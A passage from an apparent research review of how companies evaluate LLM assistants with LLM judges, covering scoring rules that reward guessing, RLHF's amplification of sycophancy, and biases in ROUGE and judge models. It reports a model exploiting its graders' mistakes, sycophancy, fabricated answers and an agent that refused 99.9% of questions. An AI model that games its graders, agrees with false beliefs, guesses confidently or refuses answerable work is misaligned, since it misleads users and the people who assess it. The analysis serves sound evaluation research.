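Shopify decided that activation was too noisy to optimize directly because it depends on merchants' behavior. It built a judge, tuned it on hundreds of labeled conversations, and kept activation as a guardrail, a number that must not fall. Activation exposed a problem that the benchmark had missed, although the approach seems sensible.

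Activation also misses some errors. Many store owners are not engineers, and one might activate a workflow that looks right and discover weeks later that it skips some orders. Shopify now adds conversations to the training data each week if the merchant activated the workflow and the judge gave it a high score. If the judge misses a mistake too, the next model may learn to repeat it. Shopify gives no figures on how workflows performed after merchants activated them.

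### LinkedIn's search judge

*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually full set of numbers for an LLM judge, though the products it evaluates, LinkedIn's job search and people search, are not chatbots. Search teams typically rely on engagement data and occasional manual review. LinkedIn added a judge that grades each search result from 0 to 4 under a written policy. Experts on the product team labeled a few hundred examples for comparison.

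For people search, the judge's weighted kappa with the experts rose from 0.67 to 0.77 over four revisions, compared with 0.83 between experts. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so these figures are not directly comparable with Shopify's.

In the first revision, reviewers re-examined cases where the judge disagreed with the human label, and often found that a person had overlooked something deep in a long profile or job posting. Correcting these labels raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.71, which is 40% of the total improvement. Even if all the corrections were right, when staff recheck only disagreements, nearly every correction raises the judge's score, and mistakes that the judge shares with the humans go uncorrected. Rechecking a random sample of agreements as well would have given a fairer figure.

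During one production incident, the share of top-ten results that the judge rated as poor matches rose 40% in a week. The closest engagement metric, which compares how often users dismiss jobs with how often they apply, barely changed, so a team watching only user behavior would have missed the problem. Few companies have published both judge ratings and engagement metrics for the same failure.

LinkedIn also trained a small model to imitate the judge and used it to select jobs for email and app alerts. In two successive A/B tests, poor matches fell by 29% and 51%, and daily active users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. The evidence on poor matches is partly circular, since the judge was grading selections made by a model trained to imitate it. The count of daily active users doesn't depend on the judge, but Le and colleagues attribute its rise partly to more alerts, which could bring people back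 even if the matches were no better.

### Criteria drawn from clinicians' complaints

Abridge makes software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, tested whether comments from Abridge's users could produce better criteria for a judge. An LLM wrote one checklist without guidance and another from clinicians' written feedback on more than 21,000 consultations. The feedback-based checklist predicted clinicians' star ratings with 70% accuracy, compared with 62% for the other.

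The researchers also damaged good notes on purpose. When they repeated sentences or shuffled the text into incoherence, scores on the generic checklist did not change significantly, while scores on the feedback-based one fell. A team using the generic checklist could have released a version that repeated itself and seen no significant change in its scores.

Unlike most company reports, this study has a comparison group, but the comparison is not entirely even. The feedback-based checklist had 25 questions and the generic one had 10. The rating test also used clinicians' comments as input, not the notes themselves, so it shows that the questions capture what clinicians complain about. Clinicians who overlook an invented symptom will not complain about it, so a checklist built from their complaints may have no question that would catch it.

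### Labels and agreement

Maven Clinic's assistant answers questions about women's and family health. Its judges were too strict at first, according to ZenML's secondhand summary, *Scaling an AI Health Assistant from Launch to Production at Scale* (2026). One marked a conversation as incomplete whenever the assistant offered more help and the user did not reply. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at DoorDash, the delivery company, that gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a support chatbot made something up.

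| Product | Who wrote the labels | Judge's agreement with people, before and after tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropbox Dash | Company staff | Not published | Not published |
| Shopify Sidekick | Product experts | Kappa 0.02, then 0.61 | Kappa 0.69 |
| LinkedIn people search | Product experts | Weighted kappa 0.67, then 0.77 | Weighted kappa 0.83 |
| Maven Assistant | Quality reviewers, with clinicians for difficult cases | About 70%, then over 90% | Tracked, no figure given |
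| DoorDash support | Human reviewers | Not published | Not published |

Maven's agreement percentages may overstate how accurate its judge is. The assistant showed appropriate empathy in more than 90% of conversations, so a lenient judge could miss most failures and still have high percent agreement. The team knew this and looked at each type of error separately. It also created failures by deleting the sympathetic opening from good replies, although real lapses in empathy are probably harder to spot.

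The number of labels also limits how precisely a team can measure a judge's agreement with people. In *Eval-driven development*, Girme, Miller and colleagues advise teams at Airbnb to label 50 to 100 examples, including bad ones, and to aim for percent agreement in the high 80s or 90s. If a judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 examples, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

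In every row of the table, people working for the company decided what counted as a good answer. They know the product well, which helps them spot mistakes like Sidekick's tag search, but they are less likely to know what a particular customer wanted or did next.

### Whether offline gains carried over

DoorDash reduced hallucinations by 90% in simulated conversations, and Warne and colleagues say the result carried over to live use, but they don't give a live figure. The team built its test scenarios from past failures, so the 90% applies to situations that had already gone wrong, not to support conversations in general. The team also used the same judge to score dozens of designs. Choosing the highest scorer can favor designs that benefit from the judge's mistakes, much as Sidekick's training did. This risk is a good reason to publish the live figure.

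The broadest comparison of offline and live results comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) scored new versions of an assistant with a classifier trained to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They compared the predictions with 113 results from eight A/B tests. The raw score predicted the wrong direction for 31 of these results, while a score adjusted using earlier A/B tests never did. This is good evidence that a team can learn to predict live results offline, but the study predicted engagement, so it cannot show whether the winning versions gave more correct answers.

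Small gains may not be real even in offline tests. Saberidokht's *From weeks to a day* reports that one of Airbnb's judges drifted by about 1% between runs on identical data, while real improvements were typically 1–3%. About three-quarters of the LLM-written reference answers also changed from one run to the next. Airbnb now stores references and scores and reuses them when nothing has changed. This makes runs comparable, but Airbnb may keep reusing a wrong score until someone checks it.

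### Failures found by reading

DoorDash discovered its chatbot's hallucinations when people reviewed conversations from early launches. The chatbot had misread data fields and suggested policies that did not exist. The team built its LLM judge afterward, because it could not write a test for these failures until it knew about them.

William Horton, an engineer at Maven, spent much of launch day reading conversation records, according to Audible's *Building an Enterprise AI Agent for Healthcare*. The team had expected most conversations to be about scheduling or finding doctors, but 50–60% were general health questions, such as whether it is safe to eat tuna during pregnancy. An emergency check also told people to go to an emergency room when they were already in one.

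Thumbs ratings would have been a poor substitute, since users gave them in fewer than 5% of conversations. They can also penalize correct answers, since some users were frustrated when the assistant correctly told them that their employer's plan did not cover IVF. Newer models tended to follow a definite "no" with an offer to look up specific types of IVF, which raised false hopes, so Maven had to instruct them not to. This is the closest any of these companies comes to describing sycophancy, and Dropbox, Shopify, LinkedIn and DoorDash describe no test for it.

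Headway's *How we built and scaled high quality AI-generated notes* (2026) describes a judge that checks every sentence of a draft therapy note. Clinicians and trained auditors review notes that the judge failed or therapists disliked. They also review a random sample, as did the agent teams that Pan and colleagues studied. This sample matters because it can include false statements that both the therapist and the judge accepted.

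### What companies leave out

Companies choose what to publish, and several of these reports end with job advertisements. Dropbox, DoorDash and Headway all describe measuring their judges' accuracy but omit the results. Most of the failures reported are problems the team later solved. None of the reports describes a product the company withdrew or a judge that never became reliable, although both must happen.

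Few reports have a comparison group. Shopify compared its workflow model with the existing agent, and LinkedIn and Meta ran A/B tests, but DoorDash and Maven mostly describe a product before and after a series of changes. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) shows how such before-and-after comparisons can mislead. It describes a 54-day live test of sampling settings, which control how varied a design assistant's proposals are. An upgrade to the underlying model partway through shifted the metrics far more than the settings did. Without a group using the old settings at the same time, the developers could have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for the effect of their own change. An apparent change in how often users made corrections, visible after nine days, had disappeared by the end of the test.

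Abridge cites a count of 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in clinical medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomized trials.

These reports also leave the value of tuning a judge largely untested. Shopify raised its judges' kappa from 0.02 to 0.61, but it did not compare products developed with the earlier and later judges, so nobody knows how much merchants gained from the improvement.

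## Theory: why scoring can reward confident errors and agreement

Shopify's Sidekick learned to exploit mistakes in its graders. But even an error-free grader can encourage bad answers if its scoring rule gives a false answer the same mark as an honest "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason language models still make up facts.

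### Why guessing wins

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. An assistant with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Giving the assistant documents to search does not change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

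Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM judge grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that may contain factual errors. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with factual errors. A company that asks an LLM judge to grade "helpfulness" could easily create the same problem.

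*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, includes results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly compared with 16.0%. However, o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the rest. If each wrong answer loses even a tenth of the points a right answer earns, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

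Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple fix, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This lowered accuracy for all four models tested. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, but its wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to 9%, judging from the published scores. A team that rejected any change that lowered accuracy would have rejected this fix.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. Accuracy works reasonably well for comparing systems that nobody has tuned for it, since a higher score usually reflects more knowledge. But when a team chooses its prompts and models by accuracy, it also favors the ones that guess more. This can happen even if nobody trains a model on the score.

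### How large a penalty changes the choice

Suppose a wrong answer costs c points, an abstention earns 0, and the assistant has a chance p of being right. The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)c. This is greater than zero when p(1 + c) > c, which means:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a 1-point penalty for wrong answers means the assistant should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

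In the earlier support example, version A, which hands 200 of 1,000 questions to staff, scores 700 − 100c. Version B, which answers everything, scores 760 − 240c. Version A scores higher when 140c > 60, which gives the earlier break-even figure of about 0.43. The threshold formula gives the same figure, because B gets 30% of the 200 questions that A hands over right, and c/(1 + c) equals 0.30 when c is about 0.43.

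This result depends on scoring a handover as zero. If staff resolve most of these questions, so that a handover is worth 0.3 of a right answer, A ties with B even when errors carry no penalty. If each handover instead scores −0.1, the break-even penalty rises to 0.57.

A third version might beat both. Suppose B has an 80% chance of being right on 50 of the 200 questions that A hands over and about a 13% chance on the other 150. With a penalty of 1, A scores 600 and B scores 520. A version that answered the 50 easier questions and handed over the other 150 would score 630. To build it, the team would need a confidence estimate good enough to tell the two groups apart.

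### Who should set the penalty

The right penalty for an error depends on the harm it causes. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually matters less than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. They consider it impractical to match a general benchmark's penalty to real-world harm, since the harm varies with the application and the user. A company with one product can at least estimate the harm its errors cause.

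Suppose a right answer saves a $5 handover, while a wrong one costs the company $20 more than a handover. Then the penalty c is 4, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If each wrong answer also costs the customer $80, c rises to 20 and the threshold to 95%. A support department that pays for handovers but not for customers' losses will tend to set the penalty too low. Involving the people who handle complaints would make sense, as would setting a higher penalty for questions about allergies than for questions about opening hours.

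Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess when the penalty for an error is low and abstain when it is high. In their 2026 tests, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models may respond to the wording of the instruction and ignore the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. A team that sees more abstentions after editing a prompt should therefore test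 at least two thresholds before concluding that the assistant is weighing the consequences of errors.

Another option is to have separate software compare a confidence score with the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives some reason to try this, since it found that models' confidence often contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But the confidence scores need calibration on suitable questions. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than the simple "I abstain" instruction.

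### Benchmarks that subtract points for errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics, without search tools. The score is 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstentions count as zero. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

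The penalty for wrong answers changed the rankings. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But Haiku had the better score, about −6 compared with −10 when calculated from the published error rates, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

Models have since improved a great deal. The best score at launch was 4.8, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or gets partly right the remaining 9%. So when it doesn't give a fully correct answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

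Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test among the nine that make up its main index. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, which was to change the scores people already watch instead of adding specialist tests. But the penalty of 1 is a choice, and the 50% confidence threshold it sets would be far too low for an assistant that gives drug doses.

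By contrast, the company's version of a legal benchmark from Harvey gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it passes every item on the grading list. This discourages adding doubtful claims to good work, since one false claim can lose all the credit. But the lowest possible score is still zero, so there is no penalty for guessing when a model is likely to fail anyway.

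### Whether penalties produce useless caution

If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to decline almost everything. Training can produce the same behavior with only a small reward for refusing. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent trained from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing did so 99.9% of the time. If wrong answers earned nothing, it should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%. The agent probably learned to refuse before it learned to answer, because it was rarely right early in training.

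*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem. When declining an answerable question carried no penalty, the model got much better at refusing unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. Penalizing unnecessary refusals recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

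Penalizing errors can therefore make an assistant uselessly cautious, but a team can avoid this by also counting unnecessary refusals. To do so, it needs to include questions that the assistant should be able to answer. Dropbox included questions that could not be answered from its files, to check for the opposite problem of answering when the assistant should decline.

### Whether users prefer a guess

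A penalty for wrong answers makes sense if they are worse than no answer, but users can rate them as better. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people correct answers, false answers and refusals in response to general questions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

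On a five-point scale, participants rated answers, whether correct or false, about 1.9 points above refusals on average. They rated correct answers only about 0.75 points above false ones. If a refusal counts as 0 and a correct answer as 1, a false answer is worth roughly 0.7. Under that scoring, version B of the support assistant would get about 930 points and version A about 770, so a company that maximized satisfaction would be rewarding errors.

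These numbers may not carry over to a real support assistant, because participants had not chosen the questions, had nothing to lose from a false answer, and were not offered a person to ask when the system refused. Nahar, Lee and colleagues found that giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but had no significant effect when refusals were frequent. Participants also did not rate the system's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions, so caution may do little to increase users' trust in the answers an assistant does give.

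Some users may reasonably want a best guess, particularly when an error would be easy to correct. An assistant can offer one without sounding certain, for example by saying that a refund probably takes three days but that the customer should check. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained leaves no separate category for such a reply.

### How a small bias toward agreement grows

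In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. To keep the model from changing too much, developers commonly maximize:

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. A large β keeps the new model close to the original. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

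In the earlier example, a customer wrongly insists that a warranty covers water damage. Suppose the reward model scores all replies equally, except that it gives a bonus b to those that agree with the customer. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(b/β). If the original model agrees 20% of the time, its odds are 0.25. With b/β = 1, training raises the odds to 0.68, or a probability of about 40%.

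| Chance of agreeing before training | b/β = 1 | b/β = 2 | b/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A model that almost never agrees with the false claim remains fairly unlikely to agree, while an unsure model becomes much more likely to. The columns can also represent successive releases. If a company trains each release from the previous one, with b/β = 1 each time, a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time after one round, then 65%, then 83%.

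Even a mild bias among raters can greatly increase agreement. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the first answer's reward minus the second's equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. If people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, b is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. With a β of 0.2, b/β is about 2, which is enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65%.

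### The general result and its assumptions

Real rewards vary from one reply to the next. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that allows for this. On a prompt containing a false belief, let p be the original chance of agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) among agreeing replies, m₀ the average among correcting replies, and Z the average among all replies. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so their formulas multiply by it.) The change in the chance of agreement is:

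p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Under weak training, that means agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if correcting replies have the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the people who compare answers. Under weak training, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average log-odds of these raters choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one. Sycophancy doesn't necessarily rise when raters choose the agreeing reply most of the time. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine-tenths of such pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, the average log-odds are slightly negative, so training would slightly reduce sycophancy.

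The proof about raters assumes unlimited comparison data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern. The result about training assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Real systems don't fully meet any of these conditions, and the resulting errors could increase or decrease sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the rewards that public reward models gave to replies agreeing with a user's mistake and replies correcting it. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 replies of each kind. Corrections had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing replies did on roughly 30–40%. They had told the model which kind of reply to write, so the share could differ for replies a product generates without that instruction.

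They next had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. With more replies to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A company can create the same pressure without training a model, by having a judge pick the best of several drafts. The size of the judge's bonus for agreement hardly matters, because only the ranking counts. If a model agrees 20% of the time and the judge always scores agreement slightly higher, picking from four drafts raises agreement to 59%.

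Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person rating the answer is always the one who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy in that case, since people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, but they did not test this.

### Whether other rewards can cancel the bias

A reward for accuracy can offset a bonus for agreement. If replies that correct the user earn an accuracy bonus a, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp((b − a)/β), so agreement becomes less common when a is larger than b. With a/β = 2 and b/β = 1, the model that initially agreed 20% of the time would agree about 8% of the time after training.

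But the accuracy bonus works only where the judge or the raters can check the answer. A judge with the warranty text can reward the right answer about water damage. If neither the judge nor the raters can check a claim, *a* may be close to zero, leaving little to offset the agreement bonus. Sycophancy can therefore keep growing on the questions that are hardest to check, even when the accuracy reward looks strong enough on average.

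Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy, which is b in the simple example above. This would only return the model to its original 20%. The method also requires software that detects when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees. That detector is another proxy, and a model could learn vague replies that endorse the user's view without triggering it. They did not test whether their minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of training.

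The size of the effect in a product depends on b, β and how often the model agreed before training, which all vary by prompt. Its direction is easier to check. A team could write agreeing and correcting replies to mistakes its customers make, score both with the judge or reward model it already uses, and see which kind scores higher.

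## Experiments on automatic scores: text overlap, fluency and LLM judges

A quick test for sycophancy is to compare the scores of a reply that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. The same method works for other faults. Researchers change one thing about an answer, such as a fact, its length or its tone, and check whether the score changes as it should. They have tested text-overlap scores, fluency measures and LLM judges this way.

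### How ROUGE scores a sentence

Suppose the approved reference answer is "The warranty does not cover water damage" and the assistant replies, "The warranty does cover water damage." ROUGE-1 compares single words. All six words of the reply appear in the reference, so precision is 6/6. The reply contains six of the reference's seven words, so recall is 6/7. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.92.

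ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighboring words. The reply has five pairs, the reference has six, and they share four, which gives an F1 of 0.73. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that sequence is the whole reply, so the score is 0.92 again.

A true answer in different words does much worse:

| Reply | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
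|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The warranty does cover water damage" | No | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| "No, water damage falls outside the policy" | Yes | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

ROUGE treats "not" as one word among seven. The customer who reads the first reply loses the whole meaning.

### Perplexity, embedding similarity and fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment, given the ones before it. For N fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

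perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

If every fragment has a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity usually goes with familiar, fluent wording, but a false statement can be more predictable than a true one. If most shops pay refunds within three days, "three days" may have a lower perplexity than "three weeks", even when the text is about a shop that takes three weeks.

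Embedding similarity handles paraphrases better. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Texts about the same subject tend to score high. "Water damage falls outside the policy" would therefore be close to the reference, but so would the false reply, which concerns the same warranty and damage. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, pairing each word with its nearest match in the other text. Dropbox found that BERTScore gave high scores to answers that named nonexistent files.

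A judge's fluency grades don't measure accuracy either, as in the earlier refund example. Perplexity and fluency grades can catch garbled text, and embedding similarity can catch an answer on the wrong subject, but none of these metrics checks the assistant's claim against the warranty.

### How ROUGE distorted tests of hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector gives each answer a suspicion score, based for instance on its perplexity. To test a detector, researchers must first know which answers are wrong, and many have used ROUGE to label them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of this shortcut. They had two small open models answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets and labeled the answers twice. The first set of labels followed the usual ROUGE rule, which counts any answer with a ROUGE-L below 0.3 as a hallucination. The second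 came from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the reference answer.

Janiak and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gets 0.5. On one dataset, perplexity scored 0.852 at detecting the Mistral model's wrong answers when ROUGE labelled the answers, but only 0.584 when the judge labelled them. They report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower figure. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%.

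Length explains much of the difference. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, one model replied with a full sentence that gave the author and the year. Against the reference "1813", that sentence gets a ROUGE-L of about 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" gets 0.5 against "24 episodes" and counts as correct. A detector that only flagged long answers scored 0.934 with ROUGE's labels and 0.634 with the judge's. Just repeating sentences in the answers raised a detector's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

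The distortion could also lower a detector's score. For the other model, Llama, perplexity did slightly better with the judge's labels, averaging 0.725 instead of 0.715. For both models, BERTScore matched the judge's labels less well than ROUGE did, so switching to it would not have solved the problem.

In the same study, Mistral's accuracy on one dataset was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. When the researchers added five example questions with short answers to the prompt, ROUGE's figure rose to 20.9%, while the judge's fell to 35.8%. A team that chose prompts by ROUGE would have concluded that accuracy had nearly tripled, when the new prompt had mostly made the model's answers shorter.

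The judge's labels are imperfect too. Three annotators checked 200 answers, selected to include cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted. They found that 60% of the answers ROUGE flagged as hallucinations were correct, as were 26% of those the judge flagged. Both rates would probably be lower on ordinary answers, because the sample consisted of hard cases.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

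The instructions for an LLM judge usually include a rubric, a list of criteria such as "Fail any answer that contradicts the warranty." The team can also supply a reference answer or the warranty itself.

Without a reference or source document, an LLM judge has to rely on what its model learned in training. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. But a judge that has a reference may reject a correct answer that the reference omits.

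A team also chooses between grading single answers and comparing pairs. Single grades yield a pass rate, but the judge must apply a consistent standard for passing. Pairwise comparison doesn't require that standard, and Commey considers judges better suited to it. However, if two versions of the assistant both wrongly say that the warranty covers water damage, a pairwise judge can still pick a winner.

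### Position and length

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that LLM judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated such tests on two models that earlier researchers had used as judges in 2024 and five models from 2026. They gave each judge pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that should not affect the choice, such as the order, and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

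Swapping the order changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two older judges. It changed at most 6% for each of the five newer judges.

The improvement does not extend to every model that teams still use. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models released between 2024 and April 2026. The least biased model chose each position almost exactly half the time, while the most biased, the small model Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had a strong position bias, gave nearly identical verdicts when the same prompts were repeated, so a team that tested either judge only by running it twice would have found it very reliable despite the bias.

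*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested LLM judges, including several older and smaller models, in multiple languages and found that they favored the first answer on every criterion. When comparing truthfulness, judges chose whichever answer came first, even after the order was swapped, in 13.1% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 2.4%. A team can neutralize this bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of judge calls.

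Results on length conflict more. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's choice, below 0.011 for all 21 models. But in *PRIMEAPE*, when people considered two answers equally good and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Both results can be true, because the correlation across all pairs can stay close to zero even if the judge favors longer answers when two are about equally good. A team comparing two similar versions of a product will have many such pairs.

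Lukassen and colleagues had a model pad answers with redundant sentences to test the effect of length separately from content. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padding, but all five newer judges penalized it, enough to reject some better answers once they were padded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a similar split: some models favored longer answers regardless of content, while others penalized filler but rewarded added substance. Penalizing padding may not be a bias, since customers may dislike it too.

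### Confident wording

A bias toward confident wording is more serious for a company worried about confident errors. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases expressing doubt. Those judges were older models, but more recent experiments suggest the same bias. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers made one of two answers sound more assertive. With an ordinary judging prompt, this shifted verdicts toward that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. One alternative procedure cut the shift to 2 points or less, while another increased it to between 8 and 14.

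A few points matter because two versions of a product often differ by no more than that. Suppose a team adds an instruction to say "I'm not certain" when the retrieved documents are unclear. If the judge penalizes the phrase, the score can drop even when the doubt is justified, and the team may remove the instruction.

Detail can have a similar effect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favored whichever answer looked more informative. In the original test set, that answer was the wrong one in only 32% of pairs, which largely explains why the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

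In earlier work, LLM judges favored answers with invented citations, which are a sign of confidence. When Lukassen and colleagues added such citations, the 2026 judges tended to choose against the answers that had them. This may have been correct, since some of the citations were implausible. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still swayed the newer judges about as much as the older ones. On the pairs built from mathematics and science questions, the newer judges chose the better answer 94–98% of the time before irrelevant changes like these and 77–84% afterwards, averaged across the tests.

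In those pairs, both answers reached the correct result, and the worse one was only less clear. The experiment therefore shows that tone can outweigh clarity in a judge's decision, but it does not measure how often tone leads a judge to accept a false answer.

### A judge's own outputs

Commey cites earlier estimates that judges favor outputs from their own model family by 10–25% and advises using a judge from another family. Newer results are less consistent. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging text and images tended to score their own outputs higher. *Judging the Judges* found that models differed in which family they preferred and did not always prefer their own.

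Using a judge from a different model family may not help much when the judges share blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sampled one model's most confident errors and had three LLM judges from other companies grade the same cases. The judges repeated the wrong answer 242 times, compared with about 127 expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. LinkedIn found that such mistakes were common when it rechecked its own labels. Either way, agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

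### When the judge prefers an uncorrected answer

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether a judge detects that a revision has fixed a real fault. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. Another model damaged each answer in four ways: it reversed a cause and effect, removed a crucial detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command that deletes inactive accounts loses its final condition and deletes every account, but the sentence around it still reads well.

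Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 damaged answers, once with a short user comment explaining the fix and once without. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 96% of the faults with the comment and 86% without it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 81% with it and 49% without. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% with the comment and 70% without it, while the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%.

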